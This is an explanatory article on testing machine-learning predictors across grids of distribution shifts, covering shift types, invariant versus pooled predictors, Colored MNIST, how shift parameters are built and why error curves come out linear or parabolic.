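# Testing predictors across a grid of unseen shifts: how parameter sweeps measure robustness

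## Predictors, environments and the test grid

In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is a rule that takes measured inputs and returns a guess at an outcome, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray image or a pollution level from the weather. People usually fit the rule to past data and test it on new data of the same kind. The test results may not hold when the kind of data changes, which often happens in practice because hospitals differ and cameras age. A parameter sweep measures how much such changes affect a predictor's error. The experimenter builds a family of data sources that differ in one controlled respect, fits the predictor on a few of them, and measures its error on many others spaced along a scale.

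X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome. A predictor f turns X into a prediction f(X), and a loss function measures how bad that prediction is. For a numerical outcome, the usual loss is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². For a class label, the loss is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of X and Y, from which data come. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, defined the word this way, and it covers more than everyday usage would suggest. Two hospitals are two environments, but so are one hospital in two different years, or one simulator run with two different settings. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

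R_e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) following the distribution of e.

When environments differ, a predictor has a separate risk in each one. These risks cannot be observed directly, but each can be estimated by the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a finite sample from that environment. The empirical risk approximates the true risk more closely as the sample grows.

Source environments supply the training data. The experimenter uses held-out environments only for testing, never to train the predictor or choose its settings. A shift parameter is a number or vector that indexes the environments and controls how their distributions differ. The test grid is the set of parameter values at which the experimenter tests the predictor. The error curve plots risk or accuracy against the shift parameter.

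### The protocol

With these terms, a sweep goes as follows.

1. Choose a family of environments and the shift parameter that indexes it.
2. Generate training data at two or three values of the parameter, and fit each of the competing predictors to them.
3. Freeze the predictors. From here on nobody refits them or adjusts their settings.
4. At every value on the test grid, draw new data and compute each predictor's average loss.
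5. Plot the averages against the shift parameter, one curve per predictor.
6. Compare the curves, including where they cross.

Most of the assumptions are made at the first step. The family of environments has to be restricted somehow. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. No predictor could be prepared for that change, and nobody could detect it from the pictures alone. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point using worst-case risk, the largest risk over a stated set of environments. A set that is too large includes environments with arbitrary labels, which makes the goal impossible, while one that is too narrow may leave out the shift that matters in use.

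Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give a full example in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*. Their simulated data contain stable inputs, which influence the outcome, and unstable inputs, which do not but may correlate with it. To make an environment, they generate samples and keep each one with a probability that depends on a "bias rate" r. Values of r above 1 make the outcome correlate positively with some unstable inputs, values below −1 make it correlate negatively, and a larger absolute value makes the correlation stronger. In the main experiment, they trained every predictor on 2,000 samples at r = 1.7, then tested it at values from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, with 50 separate test datasets at each value. Their method did worse than ordinary least squares and the other baselines where r exceeded 1.3, near the training condition, but much better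 where r was below −1.3, a reversal that an average over the whole grid would have hidden.

This experiment used a single source environment because the method was meant to work without several. Other studies use a different grid or none. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulators, varies the most influential simulator input but fixes three levels of shift: easy, medium and hard. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) has no grid. Its simulation randomly draws 6 training environments, 12 validation environments for choosing settings and 50 test environments from the same population. This design measures how well a predictor performs in new environments from that population, but it provides little information about stronger shifts than the population contains, which a grid can be extended to cover.

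### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) summarizes them.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

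In label shift, the outcome frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from the summer, when the disease is rare, and used in the winter, when it is common. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, but the same faint shadow is more likely to mean pneumonia in the winter, so the change in P(Y) also changes P(Y|X).

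In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, P(Y|X), changes while P(X) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where people call the same drink by different names depending on where they live.

Under pure covariate shift, the best prediction for any given input stays the same, so a predictor that had learned the right rule everywhere would not need to change, whereas under concept shift no single rule based on X can be right both before and after the change. The 2020 bias-rate experiment of Kuang and colleagues is formally a covariate shift, since the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way at every r. The baselines' error still varies with r because all the predictors are linear and the true relation is not. Ordinary least squares uses an unstable input as a substitute for the missing non-linear term, which works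 only while the correlation lasts.

A single parameter can control either covariate shift or concept shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates covariate shift by transforming images, for example with blur or noise, and an intensity α sets how strong the transformation is. It creates concept shift by swapping labels according to a fixed scheme, and there α is the probability that a label is swapped. Many sweeps mix kinds of shift, and then stating what changes and what stays fixed matters more than naming the shift.

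### Pooled and invariant predictors

Most sweeps compare two ways of using the source data. A pooled predictor is trained on all the source data together to minimise the average loss, using any input that helps. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). An invariant predictor uses only relations to the outcome that stay the same in every environment considered, so it must ignore spurious features, which are inputs whose relation to the outcome changes between environments.

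A toy model from Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, is small enough to work through by hand:

- X₁ = ε₁
- Y = X₁ + ε_Y
- X₂ = Y + c + ε₂

The three ε terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and c is the shift parameter. We can think of X₁ as a cause of Y, and X₂ as a noisy gauge of Y whose offset c differs from site to site.

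Suppose there are two source environments, c = −1 and c = +1, with equal amounts of data. Pfister and colleagues show that pooled least squares puts weight (1 + v)/(2 + v) on X₁ and 1/(2 + v) on X₂, where v is the variance of c across the sources. With v = 1 the pooled predictor is ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂. Substituting the equations for Y and X₂, its error in an environment with offset c is ⅔ε_Y − ⅓ε₂ − ⅓c. Squaring and averaging gives

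risk of the pooled predictor = (5 + c²)/9.

The invariant predictor is simply X₁. Its error is ε_Y, so its risk is 1 whatever c may be.

In the source environments, the pooled predictor has lower risk than the predictor that ignores X₂ (0.67 against 1), because the gauge carries information about Y. The two tie at c = 2 and c = −2, and at c = 5 the pooled predictor's risk rises to 3.33. The pooled predictor is therefore the better choice if offsets will always stay between −1 and 1. Ignoring X₂ lowers risk only at offsets beyond ±2, so the test has to include them.

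An invariant predictor is not necessarily a good one, though. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a regression on no inputs is also invariant, but weak. In the toy model, this regression always predicts 0 and has a risk of 2 at every c, so its error curve is flat but higher than that of X₁ everywhere.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of this kind with images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard set of grey-scale handwritten digits. For each environment, they gave every image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, so a predictor that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They flipped the final label with probability p to get a colour code, and coloured the image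 red if the code was 1 and green if it was 0.

The number p is the probability that colour disagrees with the label. It is 0.2 in the first source environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A predictor that uses only colour, predicting 1 for red and 0 for green, is therefore right 80% of the time in the first source environment and 90% in the second. Both figures are higher than any predictor that uses only the digit's shape can achieve. In the test environment, the colour predictor is right 10% of the time.

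In the previous section's terms, this is a mixture of shifts, because both the images and the relation between colour and label change. Colour matches the digit's preliminary label in 65% and 70% of the source images but only 30% of the test images.

The shift parameter p can take any value from 0 to 1, but the published test uses only p = 0.9, an extrapolation far outside the sources' range of 0.1 to 0.2. Accuracy at p = 0.9 is one point on an error curve, and many different curves pass through that point. The colour-only predictor's accuracy is 1 − p, which falls to the shape-only ceiling of 75% at p = 0.25. Colour therefore stops being the better cue just beyond 0.2, the larger source value, and well before the correlation reverses. A test at 0.9 alone cannot show where this happens. It would also give 90% to a predictor that read the colours backwards, with green as 1 and red as 0, and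 rank it above any predictor that uses only digit shape. Testing ten or so values of p would show where colour stops being the better cue and expose the backwards predictor, and the images would be easy to produce because they are synthetic.

### Two neighbouring designs

Two other kinds of experiment look similar to a sweep and answer different questions.

The first design tests predictors on a fixed set of natural domains, meaning environments that researchers found rather than constructed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) is a recent example. Its domains include kitchens that differ in layout and lighting, motors that turn at speeds from 5 to 30 Hz, and recordings of speakers from different languages and cultures. A strength of this design is that the shifts are real, and the benchmark's main finding is that specialised methods gain only marginally over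 pooled training. Motor speed could be swept because it is a number, but there is no kitchen halfway between two others, so such results don't show how much shift it takes before one method overtakes another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most image datasets of this sort cover only one kind of shift. As a compromise, Kuang and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor of air pollution on one US state, tested it on ten, and ordered the states by how far their average weather readings were from the training state's.

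The second design varies the training data and keeps the test data fixed. The same study also does this, training at r = 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 and averaging the error over the same range of test environments each time. The average error rose from 0.486 to 0.514 to 0.568 for ordinary least squares, but stayed between 0.473 and 0.476 for the study's own method. This design shows how much a more biased training set harms the fitted rule, whereas a sweep over test environments holds the rule fixed and shows where it fails. Either result could be plotted as error against r, so it is worth checking whether the horizontal axis refers to training or to testing.

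### Where the practice came from

The practice developed in statistics and machine learning between roughly 2016 and 2020. In statistics, it began with a method for finding causes, introduced by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016). The method relies on a known property of causal models: given all the direct causes of an outcome, its distribution stays the same when somebody intervenes on other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. To find causes, the method searches for sets of inputs that show this invariance across experimental settings. The paper used environments to infer causes and had no grid of test conditions. *Anchor regression* (2018) moved the emphasis to prediction, with a penalty for linear models that corresponds to the change in loss under certain shifts.

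In 2018, Kuang and colleagues posed the problem of "stable prediction", which is to use data from a single environment to make predictions whose errors are both small and even across unknown environments. In their sweep, they trained at bias rates of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and plotted error against the bias rate of the test data. A year later, Arjovsky and colleagues applied the idea of invariance to neural networks, and Colored MNIST became a common test for the methods that followed. The 2020 paper then extended stable prediction from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones.

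## How a shift parameter is built and when it measures severity

A rise in error along a sweep can be interpreted clearly only if the experimenter knows what else changed with the shift parameter. Four common ways to construct the parameter differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

### Changing an equation

In the toy model of the previous section, changing the offset c changes only the equation for X₂. The distributions of X₁ and Y stay the same, and so does the effect of X₁ on Y. But the best prediction from both inputs is (X₁ + X₂ − c)/2, so for the same inputs, each unit increase in c lowers the best prediction by half a unit.

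The effect of a shift parameter depends on which term of the equation it changes. Suppose X₂ = bY + ε₂, with the slope b as the shift parameter. Y has variance 2 and ε₂ has variance 1, so X₂ has variance 2b² + 1. Increasing b from 1 to 2 raises that variance from 3 to 9 and the correlation between X₂ and Y from 0.82 to 0.94. Changing a constant offset added to X₂ would affect neither the variance nor the correlation.

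The experimenter knows exactly what stayed fixed in such a model, but the data are artificial. A compromise is to attach one artificial variable to real records, as Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did with intensive care data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They copied the label into a new yes-or-no feature, flipped that feature with a probability that depended on the environment, and left the rest of the record unchanged. The flip probability was 0.9 in the test environment. In the three training environments it was β − 0.1, β and β + 0.1, with β set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

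With β = 0.1, the new feature equals the label in the first training environment. A predictor that copies it is wrong 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test. With β = 0.5, the feature is uninformative on average in training, so a pooled predictor gains little from using it. The test environment is identical in both cases, but the expected harm is very different, so severity also depends on the training environments. Specialised methods beat pooled training only where the spurious correlation was strong, and then only slightly.

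### Selecting a biased sample from one pool

In selection, the experimenter starts from an existing pool of data and keeps some samples more often than others, depending on whether a spurious feature agrees with another variable. This changes the mix of samples without altering any of them.

In 2018, Kuang and colleagues used a bias rate r between 0 and 1 for binary data. They kept a sample with probability r if the spurious feature V equalled the outcome Y, and with probability 1 − r otherwise. The neutral value is 0.5. If V starts as a fair coin flip unrelated to Y, r is also the share of kept samples in which V and Y agree, so this axis is easy to interpret.

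The selection rule also changes the relation between the outcome and the full set of inputs, which violates the assumption behind the method under test, as the paper acknowledges. In the original pool, V does not help predict Y. After selection at r = 0.85, a person whose stable features alone leave Y at even odds has a 0.85 probability of Y = 1 when V = 1. In a second experiment, the team selected on agreement between V and a quantity computed from the stable features alone. V and Y still become correlated across the sample, but V adds no information about Y once the stable features are known.

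The 2020 experiment with numerical data follows the second approach. Kuang and colleagues kept each sample with probability

∏ |r|^(−5Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = |f(S) − sign(r)·Vᵢ|.

S stands for the stable features, f(S) for the outcome without its noise, and Vᵢ for one of the spurious features used in the selection. The product runs over all these spurious features. The main experiment has only one, so D is the mismatch between V and f(S). A sample with D = 0 always stays. A sample with D = 0.5 stays with probability 2^(−2.5) ≈ 0.18 at r = 2 and 3^(−2.5) ≈ 0.06 at r = 3.

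The sign of r sets the direction of the correlation because selection favours samples with V close to f(S) when r is positive and close to −f(S) when r is negative.

The axis leaves out no environments by skipping values between −1 and 1, because the formula would give probabilities above 1 there. At r = 1 and r = −1, every sample has probability 1, so both values describe the same environment, the unselected pool.

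Equal steps in r also produce unequal steps in shift. The formula equals exp(−5D·ln|r|), so the strength of selection grows with the logarithm of |r|, and the resulting correlation levels off even faster. In a simplified case, suppose that before selection f(S) and V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum and difference are then independent, each with variance 2, and selection at positive r removes only samples with large differences. If v is the variance of the difference after selection, the correlation between f(S) and V is (2 − v)/(2 + v).

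| r | Probability of keeping a sample with D = 0.5 | Correlation of f(S) and V after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Increasing r from 1 to 1.1 raises the correlation by 0.25, while increasing r from 2 to 3 raises it by only 0.07. An error curve plotted against r can therefore look flat at its ends simply because the environments there hardly differ.

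The same calculation shows that selection shifts the distribution of S as well as the distribution of V given S, which is the change the paper describes. After selection, the variance of f(S) is (2 + v)/4, which falls from 1 to about 0.52 at r = 3 because samples with an extreme f(S) rarely have a V that matches. Outcomes are therefore less spread out at large |r|, and this alone tends to lower the squared error. Predictors can still be compared with each other because they are all tested on the same data at each r, but the slope of any single curve reflects both the change in V given S and the smaller spread of outcomes.

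Selection also discards samples. In the simplified case, it keeps about one in ten at r = 3, so a test set of 2,000 needs a pool of about 20,000. A pool that large is easier to get from simulation than from hospital records, which is one reason to reweight samples instead of discarding them.

### Altering the inputs

Blur, added noise, rotation and recolouring change how the test items look without changing their labels. A test can therefore use the same items at every setting, which keeps outcome frequencies fixed. Image generators with adjustable shift strength also belong to this group.

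The sweep relies on the correct answer staying the same as the input is altered, and this can fail partway along the axis. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9. Heavy enough noise leaves nothing to recognise, so the error reflects lost information instead of a weakness in the predictor. Beyond 180°, a larger rotation angle also no longer means a more severe shift, since an image rotated by 350° is closer to upright than one rotated by 90°.

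In another of their constructions, Zhang and colleagues added to an existing feature noise that was correlated with the label. This noise creates a spurious relation between the feature and the label, whereas ordinary noise only weakens existing relations.

### Changing the physics of a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it by trial and error to earn a high total reward, or return. Much of this training happens in simulators, whose physical settings make convenient shift parameters. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained policies to control simulated robots, then changed the robot's mass, friction, gravity or a constant horizontal wind. They kept the sensors, motors and distribution of starting states the same. For each training setting, they trained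 12 policies from different random seeds and averaged the results for each test condition over 20 runs. For a walking robot, the return fell quickly as either mass or wind changed, and faster for mass.

They also separated systematic shift, which sets the wind once at the start of a run, from noise, which draws a new wind at every time step. A graph with "wind" on its horizontal axis could show either.

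The same shift value can differ greatly in severity from one axis to another. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, noise of scale 0.4 in the physical parameters cut the walking robot's return from about 3,756 to 2,529, while the same scale of noise in the observations cut it from about 3,724 to 938. For systematic shifts, the scale sometimes described the spread of a distribution of environments centred on the training one, so a single point on that axis averages over many environments, some of them barely shifted.

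*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, applies 42 kinds of change to simulated tabletop tasks without changing the objective or the success criterion. Moving an object can make a task impossible, so every altered task went through six rounds of review, and those that failed were removed. Of the 42 kinds of change, 22 are present from the start of a run and the other 20 occur during it.

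That timing can matter a great deal. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the receiving object had a new position from the start and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the camera was changed from the start and 60.8% when it changed during the run. Each pair compares the same kind of change, but the sizes of the changes may differ, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

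### Three conditions for a severity scale

All four constructions yield a number, and it is tempting to call that number severity. The name seems to imply three things:

1. The number orders the environments, so that a larger value means an environment further from the sources in some stated sense.
2. Harm rises with the number.
3. Nothing else changes along with it.

In the toy model, the absolute offset |c| meets these conditions for the pooled predictor, because the risk (5 + c²)/9 rises with |c| and only the offset changes. The signed offset c fails the first condition because −5 and 5 are equally far from the middle of the sources.

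The bias rate r orders the environments by correlation, but a baseline trained at r = 1.7 does worst at the negative end, so neither r nor |r| measures severity for that baseline. The spread of the outcomes also changes, which violates the third condition.

### A benchmark with three severity controls

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) tested the second condition directly in *INCONVENIENT*, using a benchmark of 200 tabular datasets and about 15,500 shifts. The benchmark varies the training sample and keeps the test population fixed, to imitate a convenience sample such as the patients of a single hospital. Harm is the performance lost by training on the biased sample instead of a representative one.

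Building a shift starts with fitting a linear model to a representative half of the data and choosing a target feature. The goal is to find a subset of that half in which the feature's coefficient is larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. Each record is scored by how strongly it pushes the coefficient in the desired direction. The search starts with the highest-scoring records, refits the model, and adds further batches until the coefficient meets the target. If the records run out first, the attempt is discarded.

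The benchmark has three severity controls:

- the smallest share of the training pool that the search may start from
- the importance of the target feature, judged by its correlation with the outcome
- the size of the requested change in the coefficient.

The team counted a control as useful if harm only rose or only fell as the control increased, and if the sweep covered a broad range of difficulty. The first two controls met both conditions. In regression, setting the search's minimum share to a tenth of the pool lowered R², the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains, by 0.09 to 0.23, and the loss shrank steadily as the minimum share grew. Distorting the most important features lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29, while distorting the least important lowered it by less than 0.07. Classification showed the same pattern.

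Coefficient size failed as a measure of severity. In regression, harm generally rose with amplification but did not reliably fall as attenuation became milder. In classification, harm changed more regularly with attenuation but showed no consistent trend with amplification.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues think the likely reason is that the untargeted coefficients moved too. They measured this collateral change as the length of the vector of changes in those coefficients, relative to the length of the original vector. The medians were:

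| Change to the target coefficient | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 26% | 109% |
| Attenuated | 61% | 107% |
| Sign reversed | 55% | 104% |

This clearly fails the third condition. In classification, the untargeted coefficients typically moved by more than their original size. The team takes these collateral changes as a sign that the shifts are realistic, since real sampling bias seldom distorts just one relation. That may well be right, but the changes also make the requested coefficient a poor measure of severity.

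The explanation fits regression better than classification. In regression, amplification changed the other coefficients least and had the more regular trend. In classification, amplification and attenuation changed the other coefficients about equally, but only attenuation behaved fairly consistently.

The search procedure may partly explain this, because it treats the requested size as a threshold and stops at the first subset that passes it. If the starting subset already triples a coefficient, requests to multiply it by 1.5 and by 2 return the same training set, so the harm cannot differ.

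The evidence for the two successful controls is also narrower than one would expect from the size of the benchmark. The check covered only 7 binary classification datasets and 20 regression datasets, chosen because they produced a shift at every setting. The plots omit two kinds of model whose failures were large enough to hide the other results. The published collection also excludes shifts that reduce performance by less than 0.1, so a test for harm that uses only that collection is guaranteed to find it.

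### Easy, medium and hard

Some benchmarks use named difficulty levels instead of a number. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) regrouped published results by which part of the interaction had changed, such as the starting state, the observations or the physics. They concluded that the same difficulty label does not correspond to the same degree of shift across parts or environments.

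Their figures for PIE-G, a method for training policies from images, illustrate the problem. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, its performance loss grew from about 24% at the easy level to 30% at the hard level under colour changes, and from about 17% to 81% under camera changes. The percentages are approximate because the team read the training scores off published graphs.

A harder level can also add a new kind of change instead of increasing the existing one. In one robot-arm benchmark, the easy level changes the background, the medium level adds moving lights and a recoloured arm, and the hard level adds a video background. Even when the levels vary only weather and lighting, performance doesn't always drop more at levels labelled harder. In a driving simulator, the performance of the method DrQ fell by about 17% at the easy level, 43% at medium and 40% at hard.

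Physical units do not solve this. Wibowo and colleagues cite results for a simulated running robot in which noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the return by 84% when it affected the observations and by 34% when it affected the actions. For Zhao and colleagues' walking robot, noise of scale 0.2 did more damage when it affected the actions (43%) than when it affected the observations (32%). So even the ranking of two axes by severity can change from one task to another.

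### Harm or distance

It is questionable whether a severity scale should require harm to rise. In the toy model, the predictor X₁ has a risk of 1 at every offset, so the offset would not count as a severity scale if judged by X₁ alone. Yet a sweep should produce a flat curve for a robust predictor. The requirement also makes the scale depend on which predictors are included, since adding robust ones flattens the average harm.

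One solution is to require that harm rise with the shift parameter only for a fixed reference, such as the pooled predictor, and to compare the other predictors with it. This works in the toy model, but a reference trained on different sources could give a different scale.

Another option is to leave harm out of the definition and measure the distance between distributions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, do this with optimal transport, which treats each distribution as a heap of sand and finds the plan for turning one heap into the other with the least total movement. Their measure of covariate shift is this minimum movement for the input distributions, plus a term that makes the best plan unique.

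Without that extra term, the distance from offset 0 to offset c in the toy model is |c|. Every gauge reading shifts by c, and no plan can move them less on average, because their mean has to shift by c. This distance is the same for every predictor, so the pooled predictor's rising curve and the flat curve of X₁ can share one axis.

For concept shift, they compare the outcome distributions at pairs of inputs, one from each environment, that the transport plan matches. Earlier definitions compared the two environments at the same input. That fails when a new environment contains inputs that never occur in the source, because the source has no outcome distribution at those inputs, so any value fits the definition. Sweeps that extrapolate are likely to run into this problem.

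Chen and Xia show how to estimate both quantities from samples. They also prove an upper bound on the error in the new environment, based on the source error and the two shifts. The bound limits how much a predictor's error can rise at a given distance, but the actual rise may be much smaller.

A poorly chosen distance can miss a shift entirely. In their air-pollution study, Kuang and colleagues measured distance by differences in the average inputs, and noted that other measures could replace it. In their main simulation, this distance would be zero between any two values of r, because the data are symmetric around zero and every input averages zero. It would miss even the change from r = 3 to r = −3, which reverses the correlations. An optimal transport distance would detect the reversal, but it depends on the units. Recording wind in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes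 the same change in wind 3.6 times as large. Optimal transport also counts a change in an input that no predictor uses as much as an equal change in one that they all rely on.

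## The shape of the error curve across environments

An error curve with eleven grid points often contains only two or three separate findings, because the method for generating the environments fixes the curve's shape before anyone runs a test.

### Mixtures give straight lines

Suppose each environment mixes two distributions, P₀ and P₁. An item comes from P₁ with probability w and from P₀ with probability 1 − w. Risk is an average over items, so the risk of a fixed predictor f in the mixture is the weighted average of its risks in the two parts:

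R_w(f) = (1 − w)·R₀(f) + w·R₁(f).

Neither R₀(f) nor R₁(f) depends on w, so the error curve is a straight line in w. This holds for any predictor f, including deep neural networks and linear regressions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) builds a training method on the same fact, that risk is linear in the probabilities of the data.

Each Colored MNIST environment is a mixture of two distributions, P₀ and P₁. Colour always agrees with the label in P₀ and always disagrees in P₁, so the weight on P₁ is the disagreement probability p. Plotted against p, the accuracy of the colour-only predictor is therefore the straight line 1 − p, and that of a perfect shape-only predictor is a flat line at 75%.

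A sweep over p = 0, 0.1, …, 1 would locate the point where the two lines cross, but so would tests at any two values of p. The other nine points only reduce sampling noise, and an even grid does that inefficiently. If every test image is equally noisy, putting half of them at p = 0 and half at p = 1 reduces the variance of the slope estimate by a factor of 2.5 compared with spreading them evenly over all eleven values.

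The intermediate points provide a check on the experiment. If they deviate from the line by more than sampling noise, either the data generator is faulty or the predictor is not the same function at every p. The predictor could change with p if it is a network that rescales its inputs by the averages of each test batch.

The published test environment is on the same line as the sources. Since 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1, any fixed predictor's accuracy at p = 0.9 is eight times its accuracy at 0.2 minus seven times its accuracy at 0.1. For the colour-only predictor, this gives 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which is correct. In principle, fresh images from the two source environments are therefore enough to calculate the result of the held-out test, but the large multipliers also magnify the noise. With 10,000 fresh images from each source, the calculated accuracy would have a standard error of about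 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 images tested directly at 0.9.

The curve has to be measured on images that were not used in training. Arjovsky and colleagues report that a network trained on the pooled data had an accuracy of 87.4% in the source environments, where p averages 0.15, and 17.1% at p = 0.9. A line through those two points would reach an impossible 101% at p = 0. The first figure probably includes memorised training images, because colour and shape together cannot support an accuracy above 85% in the source environments.

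*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots the lines for networks trained on Colored MNIST. The horizontal axis is the probability that a red digit belongs to class 0, which is almost exactly 1 − p under that paper's colouring because the two classes are nearly equally common. The lines become flatter as the training penalty on differences in risk between the source environments increases. This flattening and the height of each line are experimental results, but the lines would be straight for any network.

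The point where two lines cross depends on the loss function. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the best pooled predictor for the usual sources. They coded the label as −1 or 1 and used half the squared error as the loss. With their values, the pooled predictor's risk works out to 0.065 + 1.023p and the shape-only predictor's risk is 0.375 everywhere, so the lines cross at p ≈ 0.30. The sign of the pooled prediction always follows the colour, so its accuracy is 1 − p, which equals the shape-only predictor's 75% at p = 0.25. For p between 0.25 and 0.30, the pooled predictor therefore has a lower squared error than the shape-only predictor despite being less accurate.

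Several sweeps are mixtures even though they do not look like it. In Kuang and colleagues' 2018 selection scheme, when the spurious feature starts as a fair coin flip, the bias rate r is the weight on samples whose spurious feature agrees with the outcome, so the average loss of any fixed predictor is linear in r. The flip probability Zhang and colleagues used in their intensive care data is also a mixture weight.

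Under pure label shift, a fixed classifier's error rate is a linear function of class frequency. Suppose a pneumonia detector misses 20% of patients with the disease and raises a false alarm for 5% of those without it. If a share π of patients have pneumonia, its error rate is 0.2π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.15π. A sweep from summer to winter prevalence would only produce points on this line.

With three distributions in the mixture, the risk is a plane over the two free weights, and tests at three mixtures determine it if their weights don't all lie on one line. With two distributions, root-mean-square error is the square root of a linear function of the mixture weight, so its graph is curved, but two points still determine it. Scores that aren't based on an average over individual items, such as R², need not follow these rules.

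### A linear model gives a parabola

Many simulated sweeps change a coefficient in an equation, which does not produce a mixture. The toy model from the earlier sections shows what happens instead if the gauge's slope varies and its offset stays at zero:

- X₁ = ε₁
- Y = X₁ + ε_Y
- X₂ = θY + ε₂

The three noise terms are again independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift parameter is now θ, the number of units the gauge moves when Y rises by one. The two source environments have θ = 1 and θ = 2, with equal amounts of data from each.

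A linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the error

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − bθ)X₁ + (1 − bθ)ε_Y − bε₂.

The three terms on the right are independent, so the risk is the sum of their variances:

R_θ = (1 − a − bθ)² + (1 − bθ)² + b².

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the same formula for general coefficients and noise levels. For any fixed a and b, the formula is quadratic in θ, so the error curve is a parabola. The coefficient of θ² is 2b², so the curve is flat only if the predictor ignores X₂.

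Fitting the pooled predictor by least squares requires the averages of a few products:

| Average of | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁X₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| X₂² | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| X₁Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂Y | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The least-squares equations are a + 1.5b = 1 and 1.5a + 6b = 3, and their solution is a = b = 0.4. Substituting these weights into the risk formula gives

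risk of the pooled predictor = 0.24 + 0.32(θ − 2)².

The invariant predictor X₁ has a = 1 and b = 0, so its risk is 1 at every θ. The last column of the next table gives 1/(1 + θ²), the lowest risk any predictor could achieve in each environment if it were refitted there.

| θ | Pooled, 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ | Invariant, X₁ | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.36 | 1 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 3.12 | 1 | 0.50 |
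| 0 | 1.52 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (source) | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 (source) | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.06 |

The curves cross where 0.32(θ − 2)² = 0.76, at θ ≈ 0.46 and θ ≈ 3.54. The pooled predictor is better between these values and worse outside them. The lower crossing is 0.54 below the lowest source, and the upper crossing is 1.54 above the highest. If a sweep extended the source range by 1 in each direction, the pooled predictor would be worse at θ = 0 but still much better at θ = 3.

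Three noise-free points determine a parabola, so the rows for θ = 0, 1 and 2 are enough to calculate the rest of the pooled column. The risk changes by −0.96 from 0 to 1 and by −0.32 from 1 to 2, so the change increases by 0.64 per step. The next two changes are therefore +0.32 and +0.96, which gives a risk of 0.56 at θ = 3 and 1.52 at θ = 4. Anyone who knows a, b and the three equations can draw the curve from the formula without running the test.

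The result extends beyond this model because the squared error of a linear predictor depends on the data only through averages of squares and products, which *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also uses to compare environments. If those averages are quadratic in the shift parameter, the risk is at most quadratic too. More complicated equations can raise the degree. For example, a third input X₃ = θX₂ + noise would contain θ²Y, so the risk of a predictor that used it would be a polynomial of degree four, which takes five points to determine.

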